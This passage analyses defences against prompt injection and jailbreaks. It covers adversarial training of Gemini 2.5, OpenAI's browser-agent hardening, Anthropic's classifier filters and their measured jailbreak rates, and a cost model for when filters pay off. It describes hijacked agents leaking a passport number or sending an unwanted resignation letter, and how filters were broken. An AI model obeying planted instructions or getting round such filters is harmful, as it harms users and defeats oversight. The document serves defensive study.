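4. Fine-tune the model on the attacked inputs and the good responses, and train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of showing examples of it.

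Step 3 makes training less likely to harm the model's performance on ordinary tasks, because the good responses stay close to what the model would normally write.

The researchers first tried 1,799 prompts with attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against the hardened Gemini 2.5. Then they let three automated attacks adapt to the new model. The attacker tried to make the assistant leak a passport number through the user's email or calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar.

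| Tool and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0, no defences | Success against Gemini 2.5, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Email, attack A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, attack B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, attack C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, attack A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, attack B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, attack C | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of about 47%, which their table shows is in percentage points, from 89.4% to 42.1%. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and against that one the hardened model improves by 46 points on email and only 5 on the calendar. They write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the 18%.

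Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in much more than this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think the newer model's greater ability made the improvement in the table look smaller than it was.

In the calendar test, a written warning not to expose private information worked better than adversarial training and took much less effort. When the developers added the warning to Gemini 2.0, attack A succeeded 10.8% of the time. With both the warning and the hardened model, it succeeded 6.2% of the time. The warning therefore lowered the success rate by 89 percentage points, and the newer, hardened model lowered it by less than 5 more. The warning may also stop the assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues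 suspect that the warning suits their simple test and would do worse against attacks that unfold over several steps.

The training's effect on ordinary performance is much less clear. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies that often found a small but noticeable drop in usefulness after adversarial fine-tuning. They say their own training caused no noticeable drop, and point to the hardened model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers. That score matched other leading models, which shows that the hardened model was competitive, but not how it would have scored without the training. They count the queries their attacks needed but don't report how much computation the hardening took. Google DeepMind made all of these measurements on its own model.

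OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training as a permanent routine. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent and gave it access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't have. When the attacker finds a new type of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and ships the update. In one demonstration, before the update, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

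Such a loop shortens the time during which an attacker can reuse a trick. But OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, and no figures for lost performance or computing, so outsiders can't apply the break-even rule to its choice. It considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also has the agent ask for confirmation before purchases and other consequential actions, and recommends that users keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task allows it. Both measures limit what a successful attack can do.

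### Filters against prohibited requests

For jailbreaks, the best published results come from hardening a separate filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. One filter checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway, so users don't have to wait for the complete answer to be checked.

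These filters are themselves trained adversarially. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model generate thousands of examples of each. It disguised the examples in many ways, added attacks from an automated attacker, and trained separate language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. The developer still uses adversarial training, but only on models that detect harmful text. The main model's weights don't change, so its answers to requests that the filters let through stay the same.

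In one comparison, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people they had paid to break the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and one trained to decline harmful requests to about 14%. Adding the request filter lowered this to 2%, and adding both filters to 0.5%. (Training a model to decline is adversarial training only if the examples include attacks, and such training can do more against other prompts than it did here.)

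In the same study, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak the first version of the system. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. But no company could accept that version, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website.

A second version, built to block chemical-weapons requests, lowered the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions. The paid attackers had tested the first version, so the results for the second come only from automated tests.

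In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, later tested this design against new attackers, who found four universal jailbreaks in an average of 27 hours each. The filters in that test refused only 0.073% of traffic. The researchers then built three successors. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

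| Design | Serious breaks per million attack queries | Universal jailbreaks found | Computing, compared with the earlier design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters for request and answer | 18.7 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 8.9 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter that passes suspicious cases to a large one | 8.8 | None in the main test | 28% | 0.036% |
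| Final design, with a probe as the first stage | 5.1 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers the language model has already computed while writing its answer, so running it takes almost no extra compute. In the final design, it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, which helps decide whether to refuse. The probe can be set to flag text readily because a false alarm only leads to a second check, just as when doubtful cases are sent to human reviewers.

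The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues stress slightly overstates the new design's advantage. Their own version of the old design refused just 0.073%, and the final design refuses more than the one before it. The improvement in robustness also rests on small numbers, with one serious break of the final system in about 198,000 queries. Attackers would have found at most one break about 48% of the time if the system had been no better than the small-and-large pair, and about 12% of the time if it had been no better than the earlier design. Stronger evidence of robustness is that 1,736 hours of paid effort produced no universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using considerable effort and automated tools.

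A successful jailbreak can also be less harmful than it looks, because the answers an attacker gets through the filters may be worse than the model's normal ones. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that future attacks may degrade the answers less.

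### Attackers who keep trying

The success rate for one attempt understates the risk when an attacker can send a hundred emails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of the model by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack with hidden instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates suggest that repeated attempts kept failing in some situations and succeeded quickly in others.

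An attack's chance of success also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed. In a graphical interface, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%.

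Safeguards around the model have worked much better in browsers. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat gives rates for Opus 4.8, in May 2026, of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The later test was presumably harder, since the newer model did worse without safeguards.

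The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on the next model, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. By the formula used for an audit that finds no attacks, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. Anthropic ran this test on its own product. Gray Swan ran an outside test that also covered other settings, and found that the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

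If safeguards already hold the success rate of attacks on the browser agent to 0.5%, hardening the model further can lower that rate by at most half a percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if it barely reduces ordinary performance. Hardening could achieve much more in the graphical interface, where more than half of persistent attackers still got through.

Comparing developers is harder. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reports tests of hidden instructions in only one setting, with attacks that OpenAI already knew. Gray Swan's benchmark has a related weakness, because its attacks aren't adapted to the model under test. It uses 1,804 attacks that people devised in earlier competitions, selected because they worked on many models. Against Gemini 2.5, old attacks succeeded 18% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded up to 94.6% of the time.

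### The break-even rule with one pair of figures

Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons filters are among the few safeguards with published figures for both their benefits and their drawbacks. They lowered the success rate of attacks by about 81 percentage points and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. If wrongly refusing a request were as bad as answering a dangerous one, the filters would prevent as much harm as they cause when 0.47% of requests are attacks.

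Hardly anyone would call these errors equally bad, and the developer also has to pay for extra computing. Suppose an answer costs the developer 1 cent to generate and a wrong refusal costs 50 cents in lost goodwill. The extra computing then costs 0.237 cents per request, as much as wrongly refusing 0.47% of requests. On these assumptions, the computing costs more than the over-refusal. The table gives the break-even attack rate with and without the computing cost, and also covers the 2026 filters.

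| Cost of a successful attack compared with a wrong refusal | 2025 filters, refusals only | 2025 filters, with computing | 2026 filters, with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 100,000 times | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 120 million |

Anthropic measured the success rates, the refusals and the computing for the 2025 filters. The two prices and the cost ratios are guesses. The last column is also based on two assumptions. The first is that the 2026 filters lower the attack success rate by the same 81 percentage points, although Cunningham and colleagues tested them differently. The second is that they need 3.5% of the 23.7% extra computing measured for the 2025 filters.

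The 81-point reduction would probably be smaller against a determined attacker, because the test used automated attacks that weren't aimed at the finished system. If the filters only halved the success rate, from 86% to 43%, the break-even rates would nearly double. The cost ratio has a much larger effect, changing them ten-thousandfold between the top and bottom rows. It should also leave out harm that someone could do with the same answer from another model or a library.

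The real attack rate is also unknown, but traffic data gives a rough upper limit. The 2026 filters flagged 0.05% of ordinary requests, including both false alarms and real attacks. If they catch nearly all attacks, at most about one request in 2,000 is an attempt to get prohibited help with weapons. Even at that rate, the 2025 filters wouldn't be worth their computing at a cost ratio of 10, but at a ratio of 1,000 they would be worthwhile if as few as one in 40 of the flagged requests were a real attack.

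We don't have a figure for Gemini 2.5's loss on ordinary tasks, but the rule can show how large a loss would be acceptable. Suppose one in 100,000 of the emails and calendar entries an assistant reads contains an attack, and obeying it does 1,000 times as much harm as failing an ordinary task. Against the strongest attack in the table, hardening is then worth a loss of up to 0.46 points on email and 0.05 points on the calendar. Leaderboard scores aren't precise enough to reveal a loss that small, so "no noticeable drop" doesn't show that the loss is acceptable.

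### The same model with different safeguards

The break-even rate differs between users, and some developers now act on that. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to their *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has additional filters for biology, cybersecurity and other areas where the same knowledge can help or harm. Vetted people and organisations get Mythos 5.1, with some of those filters relaxed. At release, Anthropic had relaxed the filters for the life sciences and planned to do the same for cybersecurity soon.

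This arrangement varies safeguards in general, not adversarial training. Both groups get whatever resistance Anthropic trained into the weights, along with any loss in ordinary performance from that training. A developer can loosen a filter for one laboratory and leave it in place for everyone else, which is a good reason to put protection against prohibited requests into filters where possible.

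The same filter can be worthwhile for the public but not for vetted biologists. Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter lowers the success rate of attacks by 81 percentage points. Among the public, it wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, and one request in 100,000 is an attack. Among vetted biologists, it wrongly refuses 2%, because much of their work resembles what the filter is meant to block, and one request in a million is an attack. Ignoring computing costs, the filter is worthwhile for the public if a successful attack is at least 62 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and for the biologists only if it is about 25,000 times as bad. Wrong refusals may also do more harm to a biologist, since each can hold up a day's work. But a malicious vetted expert, or a thief with an expert's password, might do more harm with the answers.

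Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters broad because the model is more capable than its predecessors. It says they will block some harmless requests, more often than the filters on Opus 5 but less often than those on Fable 5 did at launch. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a user with a harmless question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. An attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already gives. In the break-even rule, this fallback reduces the loss from an ordinary error.

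Switching to an older model helps only if users can see the switch, because then they know to check the weaker answer or go elsewhere. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its previous public model, it said it would limit the model's help with developing advanced AI without telling the user. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it dropped the plan within 48 hours of a strong negative reaction. Anthropic now makes every switch to the older model visible.

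Anthropic measured how often its models refused harmless questions about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Without any added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of them, compared with 0.09% for Opus 5. With the written instructions that precede every conversation on Anthropic's website, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34%. The same instructions raised the share of harmful requests that it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. If refusing a harmless request were as bad as mishandling a harmful one, the instructions would be worthwhile once 6.5% of such sensitive requests were harmful. If mishandling a harmful request were 100 times as bad, they would be worthwhile at 0.07%. These tests left out the additional filters, so the 0.34% doesn't include the harmless cybersecurity requests that Anthropic expects them to block.

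Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did get a complete exploit, but a weaker model had supplied critical steps. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 questions. Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. Results from the first weeks may not hold, because the attackers who broke the 2025 design described by Cunningham and colleagues came later.

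Vetting customers doesn't protect against hidden instructions, because someone other than the customer plants them. A trusted laboratory's agent reads the same web pages and receives the same unsolicited emails as anyone else's, and a successful attack may do more harm if the laboratory has given the agent access to valuable data. The developer therefore has no low-risk group to exempt from protection against this threat, so it is less of a drawback that adversarial training affects every user.
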